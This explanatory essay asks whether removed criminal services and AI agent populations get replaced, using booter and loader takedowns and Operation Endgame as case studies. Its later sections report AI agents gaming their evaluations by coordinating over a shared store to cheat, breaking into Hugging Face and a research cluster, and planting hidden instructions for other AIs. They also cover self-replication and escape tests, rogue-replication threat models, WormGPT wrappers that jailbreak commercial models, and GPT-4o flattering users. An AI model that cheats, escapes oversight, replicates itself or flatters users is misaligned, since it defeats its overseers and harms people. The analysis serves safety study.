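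### Rivals that depend on the service police removed

A market can have dozens of sellers but very little spare capacity. About fifty booters are active at any time, but only the top ten carry out many attacks. Smaller ones often resell the attack capacity of larger ones. One provider told Collier and colleagues that 70 per cent of its attack capacity came from other sites. Another said if its service went down, more resellers than it could count would go down too.

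The records of the booters seized in December 2022 show the same dependence. Other programs had been sending them automated orders in about 1,400 sessions a day, and the number of sessions fell below 300 within a week. Ten booters had received 97 per cent of these orders. Some came from ordinary customers with their own software, but many probably came from resellers. The resellers' customers could lose their supplier even if they had never heard of the booter that police seized.

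The people who run the servers are scarce too. After the FBI's action in December 2018, several server managers left the business, including one who told the researchers that the work was too tedious to justify the risk. Their departure damaged booters that police had not targeted.

### Operation Endgame

Loader customers had more independent suppliers to choose from, so removing one at a time achieved less. Operation Endgame, an international police campaign, tries to solve this by striking several services at once and later going after others. Its public actions began in May 2024, according to ITPro's *Seized database helps Europol snare botnet customers in ‘Operation Endgame’ follow-up sting*. Eurojust's *Authorities continue to protect citizens from cybercriminals during major malware operation* (2025) covers the third main strike.

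| Date | Main targets | Servers | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | IcedID, SystemBC, Pikabot, SmokeLoader, Bumblebee | Over 100 | Over 2,000 |
| May 2025 | Bumblebee, Latrodectus, Qakbot, HijackLoader, DanaBot, Trickbot, WarmCookie | About 300 | 650 |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, a botnet | 1,025 | 20 |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, StealC, Amadey | 326 | 142 |
| November 2026 | CastleRAT, Gootloader, StealC | 235 | 257 |

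After a takedown, police have often targeted the supplier that customers moved to next. Pikabot picked up one of Qakbot's main distributors in late 2023, and police struck it the following May. Latrodectus then expanded, and police struck it a year later. Rhadamanthys grew after the seizure of Lumma, and police struck it about six months after that seizure. In principle, these follow-up strikes remove spare capacity just as displaced customers start to use it. But Vidar, the leading infostealer since November 2025, is not among the named targets, so infostealer customers have always had a large supplier to move to.

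The best figure for the campaign's combined effect comes from Proofpoint, which tracks malware sent by email. Malware that Endgame has targeted fell from 17 per cent of email malware campaigns in February 2023 to 1 per cent in September 2025, which suggests that the targeted services did not simply recover between strikes.

Endgame can't account for the whole decline, because the comparison starts in February 2023, 15 months before the first strike. Qakbot was among the later targets, but the FBI had already disrupted it in August 2023. Bumblebee had also declined early. Proofpoint (2024) counted more than 200 Bumblebee campaigns from March 2022 onwards, but fewer than ten of them came in 2024, before or around the time of the first strike. An April 2024 figure would be a much better starting point. The figures are also shares of all campaigns, so they don't show whether total malware fell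 or something else replaced it.

Criminals turned to remote monitoring and management (RMM) software for some of the work loaders had done. IT departments use this software to repair computers from a distance. *Goodbye loaders hello RMM*, a paper published by Virus Bulletin, describes criminals emailing it to people. Once a victim installs it, the criminal can control the machine and add ransomware, much as with a loader. Criminals had used these tools in telephone scams for years, but rarely sent them directly by email until mid-2024.

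SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the switch to legitimate software coincided with a decline in loaders, as many initial access brokers cut back or stopped after Operation Endgame. The timing fits displacement to a new method but doesn't prove it, because legitimate software is also less likely to trigger antivirus alarms, which would have been a good reason to switch anyway. This substitute is harder for police to disrupt, because they can seize a loader's servers but can't take down a product that thousands of honest companies use.

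Endgame's second strike looks less successful when measured by the number of botnet control servers. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* for July to December 2025 counted 21,425 of them, up 24 per cent from the previous six months, even though police had acted against seven kinds of malware in May. The update for January to June 2026 recorded a 30 per cent fall. Neither change is a reliable measure of the strikes' effect, because the counts include security-testing tools that criminals misuse. These tools made up 38.6 per cent of the total in early 2026, and the count for one of them, Cobalt Strike, fell by 68 per cent. Most of the June 2026 strike's effect would also have come too late to appear in the figures.

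Results vary by service. Latrodectus resurfaced within months of Endgame's May 2025 strike. Arnold expects VenomRAT to decline for longer, because police in Greece arrested its main suspect. Endgame has also targeted customers. When police questioned people listed in SmokeLoader's seized database, several let investigators examine their devices, and some were reselling SmokeLoader's services at a markup.

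### How cheap it is to start again

Criminals can get working malware for very little money, and people set up booters from ready-made scripts. Since some gaps don't refill quickly, newcomers must need more than software.

New booter services did little to fill the gap after the December 2018 takedown. A few appeared immediately but closed within weeks. More followed after a month, but total attacks hardly rose. Collier and colleagues suggest that the publicity had put customers off, or that customers could not find the new sites. By contrast, small new services accounted for most of the recovery after the December 2022 seizures. The software was easy to get in both cases, so its price can't explain the difference.

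Running the service and winning customers are still difficult. Many small booters try to produce their own attack power, find the server work too hard and go back to reselling someone else's. They also have no reputation, which matters because customers worry about fraud and the police.

AI models that write software reduce what is already the smallest expense in the business. This saves almost nothing for a booter built from free scripts, but it could save more for a loader or infostealer, whose developers must keep changing the code to avoid antivirus programs. An AI system that could manage servers and answer customers would do more to make it easier to enter the business, because it would take over the tedious work that drove people out in 2018. Existing operators could use it too, so it might increase rivals' spare capacity as much as it helped newcomers.

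AI can't give a new seller a reputation, though. If anyone can set up a convincing criminal website in an afternoon, customers will have more fakes to sort through, and established names may become more valuable. Researchers could test whether AI has made entry easier by counting the services that open in the three months after each takedown and how many of them win, say, 1 per cent of the market. If it has, both numbers should have risen since 2024 for takedowns of similar size.

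Police can discourage entry by making the work feel riskier. One former booter provider said he quit after American law enforcement emailed him a warning. Arrests have worked less well. The 2021 study counted 45 arrests in five campaigns against booters. Three of those campaigns, which accounted for 38 of the arrests, had no significant effect on attacks. Operators outside the United States and Europe assumed, usually correctly, that police would not pursue them.

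### What each intervention does in the model

Results in the same invented market are quite different depending on which condition police attack. A "customer-week" is one week that one customer spends waiting for a substitute. New places open at the end of each week.

| Intervention | Seek a substitute | Places at once | New places a week | Weeks until all are served | Customers lost for good | Customer-weeks of waiting |
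|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takedown alone | 600 | 400 | 50 | 4 | 400 | 500 |
| With adverts and fake sites | 450 | 400 | 50 | 1 | 550 | 50 |
| With strikes on rivals | 600 | 100 | 50 | 10 | 400 | 2,750 |
| With costlier entry | 600 | 400 | 20 | 10 | 400 | 1,100 |
| With pressure on banks or hosts | 600 | 200 | 10 | 40 | 400 | 8,200 |

Adverts and fake sites produce the fastest recovery but also the largest permanent loss of customers, so a researcher who measured only recovery time would rank them worst. The other three interventions drive away no extra customers but make people wait longer. Pressure on banks or hosts has the greatest effect because existing rivals and newcomers both need their services.

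The strike on rivals would do more than the table suggests, since the rivals' own customers would also be looking for places. Some customers may also give up waiting. If a tenth of those still waiting gave up each week, after the new places had filled, another 26 customers would be lost with the takedown alone and another 146 with the takedown and strikes on rivals. Delay can therefore lead to a lasting reduction, but only if customers give up waiting.

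### Futile, or worth the delay

Critics of takedowns can point to how quickly booter attacks recovered. Arnold repeats an old saying among people who fight botnets that takedowns without arrests merely produce "smarter criminals". Criminals' move from loaders to legitimate remote-control software is a fair example.

Defenders of takedowns reply that a temporary reduction still spares some victims. If attacks were 32 per cent below forecast for ten weeks after the December 2018 operation, it prevented 3.2 weeks' worth of normal attacks, or about 6 per cent of a year's total. A fall of 20 to 40 per cent for six weeks after the December 2022 seizures would be 1.2 to 2.4 weeks' worth. Both estimates are probably too high, because attacks had already slumped in autumn 2018 and the 2022 seizures coincided with the usual Christmas lull. But nearly half of the booters seized in 2022 never came back,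 and spam pharmacies that lost a bank sometimes lost more than $1 million with it.

It is hard to say whether this justifies the expense without knowing what the operations cost. The British adverts are the exception, because they cost a few thousand pounds, which is very little for six months without growth in attacks. Police could run them all year and still spend less than on a single international raid.

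How much a delay helps also depends on the crime. A teenager who wants to knock an opponent out of tonight's game has no use for a booter next month, so a short outage prevents that attack altogether. A ransomware affiliate can wait a month and attack the same company, unless the company has patched its systems or changed its stolen passwords by then.

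## Whether other AI agents would replace a removed population

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. One company or criminal can run thousands of them at once. If the agents share a model, an origin or an aim, somebody may be able to remove them as a group, for instance by withdrawing the model or closing the accounts they run on. Anyone who has watched rivals grow after a botnet takedown might expect other agents to fill the gap. The argument has four premises:

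1. The removed agents lived on a resource or a demand that others could use.
2. That resource or demand survives the removal.
3. Other agents that are able and inclined to use it exist, or somebody can soon make them.
4. They expand before anyone closes off the resource.

If all four premises hold, the niche refills. They overlap with the five conditions for criminal markets but add that the replacement must be inclined to fill the niche. A ransomware affiliate who has lost a loader obviously wants another, but an agent's inclinations come from its training and instructions, and a different agent may not share them.

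### How well the premises hold up

Agents need computing power, and some need money or paying users. These resources are seldom tied to one model, which supports the first premise. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's engineers tried to investigate with OpenAI's tools. Defense One (2026) reports that safeguards against misuse blocked them, so they switched to a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Criminals can switch models in the same way.

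Some people want one particular model, however, and don't accept a newer one as a replacement. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and brought it back for paying users after they protested. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the backlash, of which 402 expressed an emotional attachment to the model. Other users had spent a long time learning its quirks and complained that GPT-5 was less creative. But such users seem to be rare. When OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT for good that February, only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

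The second premise is plausible because shutting down agents doesn't in itself affect their customers, their victims or the computers they ran on. But whoever removes the agents usually learns how they operated. A company that finds agents using stolen passwords will cancel those passwords, so the next agents can't use them either.

For the third premise, there is good evidence that AI agents are able to spread. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) found that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could copy themselves. Evidence that agents would be inclined to do so is harder to interpret. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* cites a British government study of cybersecurity tests in which every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. But cheating on a test is very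 different from seeking out the fraud victims or computers that other agents have left behind.

*Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, as saying that OpenAI's agents "did exactly what they were trained to do". If he is right, agents with different training might not take the same opportunity. But companies that train their agents in similar ways would probably get similar behaviour.

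People who defend the fourth premise can point to how quickly software copies itself. If a rival population grows at a steady rate, the time it needs to match the removed one is:

Time to refill = doubling time × log₂(removed population / rival's starting size)

Suppose a company removes 1,000 agents and a rival has ten. To reach 1,000, the rival must double about 6.6 times, which takes about a week if it doubles daily and a month and a half if it doubles weekly. If cloud companies can shut the rival out after two weeks, it fills the gap at the daily rate but reaches only 40 agents at the weekly rate.

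Fast copying alone doesn't show that a removal would help a rival grow, though. If the rival was already doubling every day while the 1,000 agents were running, they weren't holding it back. Without the removal, it would have reached 1,000 on the same day, for a total of 2,000 agents instead of 1,000. The rival's growth would still be harmful, but the removal would have halved the total. Competitive release requires the two populations to compete for something scarce.

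John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that the best models need massive data centres and that few places in the world could host them. If computing power is that scarce, removing one population of AI agents might free some for another, but the scarcity would also limit how fast the second population could grow.

### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

The closest thing to a real test took place inside OpenAI, shortly before and during the Hugging Face attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at the company for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI gave agents difficult cybersecurity tasks, many of them impossible, and meant to keep the agents apart. Some agents discovered they could leave each other messages in a shared software store, and used it to look for ways to cheat.

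On 6 July, after an outage led to a security investigation, OpenAI replaced the store with a fresh copy, which erased every message. It let experiments resume the next day, and the first new agents in the investigators' data started at about 21:00. Within 20 hours, some agents were leaving messages again. Late on 8 July, an agent that didn't know about any earlier message board started the one that became the main board. About 1,200 agents eventually used it, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

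This is an observed case of very quick refilling. The agents were newcomers who had to discover everything for themselves, so this was neither resurgence nor displacement. They succeeded because, although OpenAI had removed the messages, the store still allowed new ones and the impossible tasks still gave agents a reason to cheat.

This case is weaker evidence about whether rivals would fill the gap. OpenAI itself met the third premise by launching tens of thousands of new agents. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on one unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, so no competitor's agents filled the gap.

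A second removal came at about 01:30 on 12 July, when many of the agents on the board stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process shut them down. Activity fell sharply, and on 13 July Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. Some noticed that their access no longer worked and simply waited. The investigators don't describe anyone filling this gap, but the period they studied ended that day.

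The difference between the two outcomes fits the argument's second premise, since the first removal left the opportunity open and a lockout followed the second. But activity had already fallen before the lockout, partly because the attack wasn't producing the information the agents were looking for. A day or so is also a short time to look for a recovery.

Platformer quotes OpenAI's report that between 13 and 19 July agents gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. The published accounts do not show that this later break-in was displacement caused by the lockout from Hugging Face. Agents had already gained similar access to another OpenAI system in June, before the Hugging Face attack began.

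A company can prevent replacement by deciding not to launch another 10,000 agents, whereas police cannot stop somebody from opening another booter. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), OpenAI slowed its development of new models while it strengthened its safeguards.

### Agents rented out to criminals

The case most like a botnet takedown would be police shutting down a service that rents out agents to write phishing emails or break into company networks. The customers would still want the work done, and most would not care which model did it.

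The nearest precedent is WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals in 2023. It answered questions and wrote text but didn't carry out long tasks, so it is a precedent for the market more than for the technology. Its developer started work in February 2023 and offered it on Hack Forums in March, according to Hackread's *WormGPT Makes a Comeback Using Jailbroken Grok and Mixtral Models*. WormGPT was based on GPT-J, an open model from 2021, and subscriptions cost €60 to €100 a month.

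Krebs on Security (2023) described WormGPT's developer as a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer who had begun to restrict what customers could do because they were trying to use the service for ransomware and phishing. It closed on 8 August, the date of that article. Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 reports that the developer blamed the negative publicity. So WormGPT closed because of public exposure, not a police takedown. Public exposure also damaged the infostealer Lumma.

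Successors to WormGPT appeared under the same name. The Decoder's *Cybercriminals are upgrading WormGPT with new AI models* describes two that criminals distributed through Telegram. One sent customers' requests to xAI's Grok model with instructions designed to get around its safeguards. The other did the same with Mistral's Mixtral model. Unit 42 also lists a WormGPT 4 and argues that the original had established "the blueprint, the demand and the brand".

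These accounts are evidence that newcomers entered, but not that they replaced what was lost. None of them gives customer numbers for the original or its successors, so nobody can calculate a refill ratio. The number of services called WormGPT is also a poor measure of replacement. The successors described by The Decoder used different models and apparently had different sellers, who may have chosen the name because it was famous.

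The market may also have been small. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime forums, found bursts of interest in "Dark AI" services, but much of it was long discussions about the future of crime and excited posts from people trying the tools. The answers users pasted into these threads were mostly very general. Ways around the safeguards on ordinary chatbots also became harder to find after late 2024 and usually worked for a week at most.

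A criminal who lost WormGPT could turn to an ordinary chatbot instead of another one made for crime. Forum users said that the Chinese model DeepSeek had lighter safeguards than its American competitors. Closing WormGPT may therefore have hardly changed the supply of AI that will help with crime, even though the niche for chatbots sold to criminals emptied briefly before partly refilling.

Rented agents would probably be replaced faster than loaders were, because sellers need to build very little themselves. WormGPT's successors were mostly wrappers around other companies' models. Some are fragile as a result, because xAI can close the account behind the Grok version and improve its safeguards, which might disable several resellers at once. Mistral can't do the same to copies of Mixtral that people have already downloaded. Open-weight models therefore strengthen the third premise a good deal,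 but they matter less to the first, since criminals wanted this kind of help anyway.

Much of this is conjecture, because no published study has followed the customers of a criminal agent service after it closed. Booter attacks returned to their usual level within about six to ten weeks of the largest seizures. If agent services follow the same pattern, any successor would do roughly as much harm as the service it replaced, and a takedown would mainly interrupt that harm for a while.

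### Copies that pay for their own computing

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, described a more alarming scenario in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). A model's weights get out through theft, publication or the model's own actions. Its copies then earn money, for instance by email fraud against businesses, and spend it on computing power to run more copies. METR found no decisive barrier to such a population growing very large, and thought the authorities might struggle to find all the computers if the agents hid them well.

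Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technology, gave Ortutay a similar account. He said that if agents moved to rented computers, the company that made them would be unable to reach them, because the agents would be paying the rent themselves or whoever was paying wouldn't know they were there.

No population of escaped AI agents is known to exist. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes full escape, which was still hypothetical in October 2026, from breaking into other systems and breaking out of a test environment, which have both happened. Any claim about how escaped agents would respond to a removal is therefore conjecture, though tests have shown that some of the steps involved are possible.

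In 2025 UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, tested five leading models on 86 tasks an escaping agent might need to do. The models could rent computers from cloud companies and copy model weights protected by simple security. They struggled to pass the identity checks that many companies require and to stay on a computer for a long time. The institute concluded that none of the models was a credible threat at the time. It also cautioned that its tests covered separate tasks rather than the whole process, so a model that passed all of them might still fail to replicate.

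A year later, Palisade Research tested a whole cycle of self-replication. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that three open-weight Qwen models each broke into a vulnerable test server and copied themselves onto it, and that the copies then did the same to new targets. One small model succeeded 33 per cent of the time and a larger one 19 per cent.

A population grows only if each copy produces, on average, more than one further copy before somebody shuts it down. That takes just over three attempts per copy at a success rate of 33 per cent, and more than five at 19 per cent. Real servers are probably harder targets than those in the test, but a copy that nobody notices can keep trying.

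The result partly answers Thickstun, who said fears of a takeover would be more realistic if there were evidence that models could copy themselves to other systems. Palisade had published such evidence in May, four months before his remarks appeared. Its small model ran on a single data-centre chip, so it didn't need a massive data centre. His objection about data centres still applies to the most capable models, which would need facilities whose owners are easier to find. Weaker agents could hide in many places but might not earn enough to keep running.

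If the authorities removed a population like this, fraud would still be profitable, and other people would still want the money. Human criminals already compete for the same victims and might take over some of the business. The victims would then notice little difference, even if no agent ever returned.

For other agents, the cost of computing could decide the matter. Take a type of fraud that brings in $10,000 a day and agents that each cost $50 a day to run. The money supports 200 agents, and two unrelated models share it, one with 150 copies and the other with 50. Here is what might happen if the authorities removed the 150:

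| Response of the cloud companies | Daily cost per agent | Agents the fraud supports | Rival's gain | Refill ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | 200 | 150 | 1.0 |
| Stricter checks | $100 | 100 | 50 | 0.33 |
| Much stricter checks | $200 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The fraud is worth the same in every row. Police have never managed to stop email fraud, but a fairly small number of companies rent out large amounts of computing power, and they can ask who is paying. Agents that hacked into computers instead of renting them would avoid these checks, but they would risk being discovered by the owners, and that risk would grow as they took more machines.

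Because the agents are copies of one model, they tend to make the same mistakes, so a method that detects one may detect most of the others. This would make a removal more complete, but the survivors could still multiply, which would be resurgence rather than replacement by a rival. Detecting agents that run on a different model might require a different method.

If the agents run on a model with open weights, shutting down every running copy still leaves the weights on other people's computers, and someone could start new copies the same day. The model's maker can withdraw it permanently only if the weights are closed and nobody else has a stolen copy.

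Repeated removals might select for agents that are harder to catch. Two broader works list selection pressure among the risks that arise when many AI systems interact: *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a classification of such risks, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one of whom suspected that people would lose track of millions of agents. Selection requires agents to differ from one another and pass those differences on. Exact copies differ only in their instructions and the notes they keep, so selection would act on those or on competing models. Nobody seems to have observed such selection after a removal.

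### Agents with an aim of their own

The third case is a population that pursues a goal nobody else shares. For example, a company might accidentally train its agents to prevent anyone from replacing their model, and the agents might hide copies of themselves and mislead their supervisors to do it. No customer would pay for this, and no rival would be waiting to take it over.

If the company removed those agents, others might well use the same computers. But the new agents would use them to write code or answer customers' questions. Three of the four premises could hold without the danger coming back, because the new agents would not be inclined to do what the old ones did.

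OpenAI's agents in July had such an odd aim that it is hard to think of anyone who would have carried on their work after they were gone. By the time they attacked Hugging Face, they already knew how to produce the answers to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were trying to learn more about an automated scorer, which they expected to check whether they had solved the tasks honestly. OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that checked this.

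An unusual aim can still return in two ways, and one is inheritance. The agent that started the main message board was running short of its computing budget when a new agent appeared with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent handed over its notes, and the second went on to direct work by hundreds of others. Because the second agent already had the same task, it inherited knowledge more than an aim. But agents with many different tasks also joined the attack, and over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board at its height took part.

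Agents can also leave material for others without direct contact. IT Brief UK reports that separate agents in a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK institute appeared to reuse public material that others had left online. One tried to plant hidden instructions for other AI systems. If a company shuts down such agents but doesn't find what they left, an agent with no such aim of its own might pick it up.

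Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, has suggested a more serious possibility, Platformer reports, in which a group of agents secretly established inside an AI company could try to recruit newer models and make them loyal to the group. The replacement would then share the old population's aim, because the old population had trained it. This is conjecture, but it is the best reason to think that even an unusual aim could survive a removal that came too late.

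The other way is for the same conditions to produce the aim again. Erasing the messages on 6 July prevented later agents from inheriting the aim, but two days later agents were cooperating to cheat again because they faced the same impossible tasks and had the same means of communication. A company that removes badly behaved agents but keeps the training or test that caused the behavior should expect their replacements to behave badly too.

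A new model won't necessarily be better either. OpenAI cancelled the October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a later model, because it had failed safety tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). The company said that the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI therefore couldn't count on its next model to be a safe replacement and had to test it, though the failed tests don't show that the model shared the aims of the agents in July.

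### A successor can do the same job without the same harm

A rival that fills the gap left by a removal performs the same function, but may not have the same aim as its predecessor. This rarely matters for booters and loaders, because the function is itself the crime and any successful rival will cause similar harm. With AI agents, however, whether a removal succeeded can depend on the replacement's aim.

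GPT-4o is a useful example, though it was a product and not a population of rogue agents. Critics mainly complained that it flattered users and encouraged their delusions. Many people still wanted a companion after it was gone, and PC Gamer's *People with AI partners are looking for a 'new home'* describes users who hoped to move their AI partners elsewhere. There were plenty of alternatives, so the first three premises held.

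Platformer reports figures on those alternatives from Transluce, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, which simulated conversations between chatbots and users in distress. GPT-4o encouraged delusions in 82 per cent of chats and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 6 per cent. Grok 4.5, the worst of the current chatbots on this measure, did so in 36 per cent. So even if every GPT-4o user had moved to Grok 4.5, the rate would have fallen by more than half.

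The users were simulated, and real people who looked for a new AI partner may have chosen one that flattered them as much as GPT-4o had, or encouraged it to do so. Nobody seems to have tracked where they went. Still, even if other models replaced GPT-4o, its removal need not have been a failure, because its function was companionship and the delusions came from how it performed that function.

A company that withdraws a model can often choose what replaces it. *When the Model Retires* (2026) studied open-source applications that had to stop using a retired model. Between 68 and 74 per cent stayed with the same provider, usually moving to the successor it recommended, and 8 per cent switched to another provider. Applications that had broken during the change were no more likely to leave, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. Police can't influence a loader's customers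 in this way, because they can't offer them a safer loader.

These developers were ordinary customers, and staying was their easiest choice. Criminals whose requests a provider keeps refusing have a strong reason to leave. The 8 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to what the customers of a criminal agent service would do.

The three cases come out differently once the function and the aim are separate:

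| Removed population | What others could restore | Would the danger return? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents rented to criminals | Help with crime | Probably, since customers supply the aim | Successors to WormGPT observed, but no customer counts |
| Copies funded by fraud | The fraud, by agents or people | The fraud probably would. Uncontrolled copying might not | Steps observed in tests, but no known population |
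| Agents with an unusual aim | Use of the same computing power | Only if others inherit the aim or the same conditions recreate it | Both partly observed in July 2026, but no lasting population |

The second row is mixed because such a population would both steal money, which many others are ready to do, and be a growing group of agents that nobody controlled. If human criminals took over the fraud, the victims would be no better off, but the uncontrolled group of agents would be gone. Someone who counted only the money lost would miss that benefit and call the removal a failure.

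It will often be unclear beforehand whether the danger comes from a particular model or from the situation it is in. OpenAI could test this by running other developers' models on the tasks it set in July, in a sealed copy of the same environment. If those models also organised to cheat, replacing the original model would achieve little until OpenAI changed the tasks and closed the means of communication. If they didn't, withdrawing the model might be enough. The July attack involved agents running on two different models, which suggests that the situation was the cause. But OpenAI made both models, and one of its researchers told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases.
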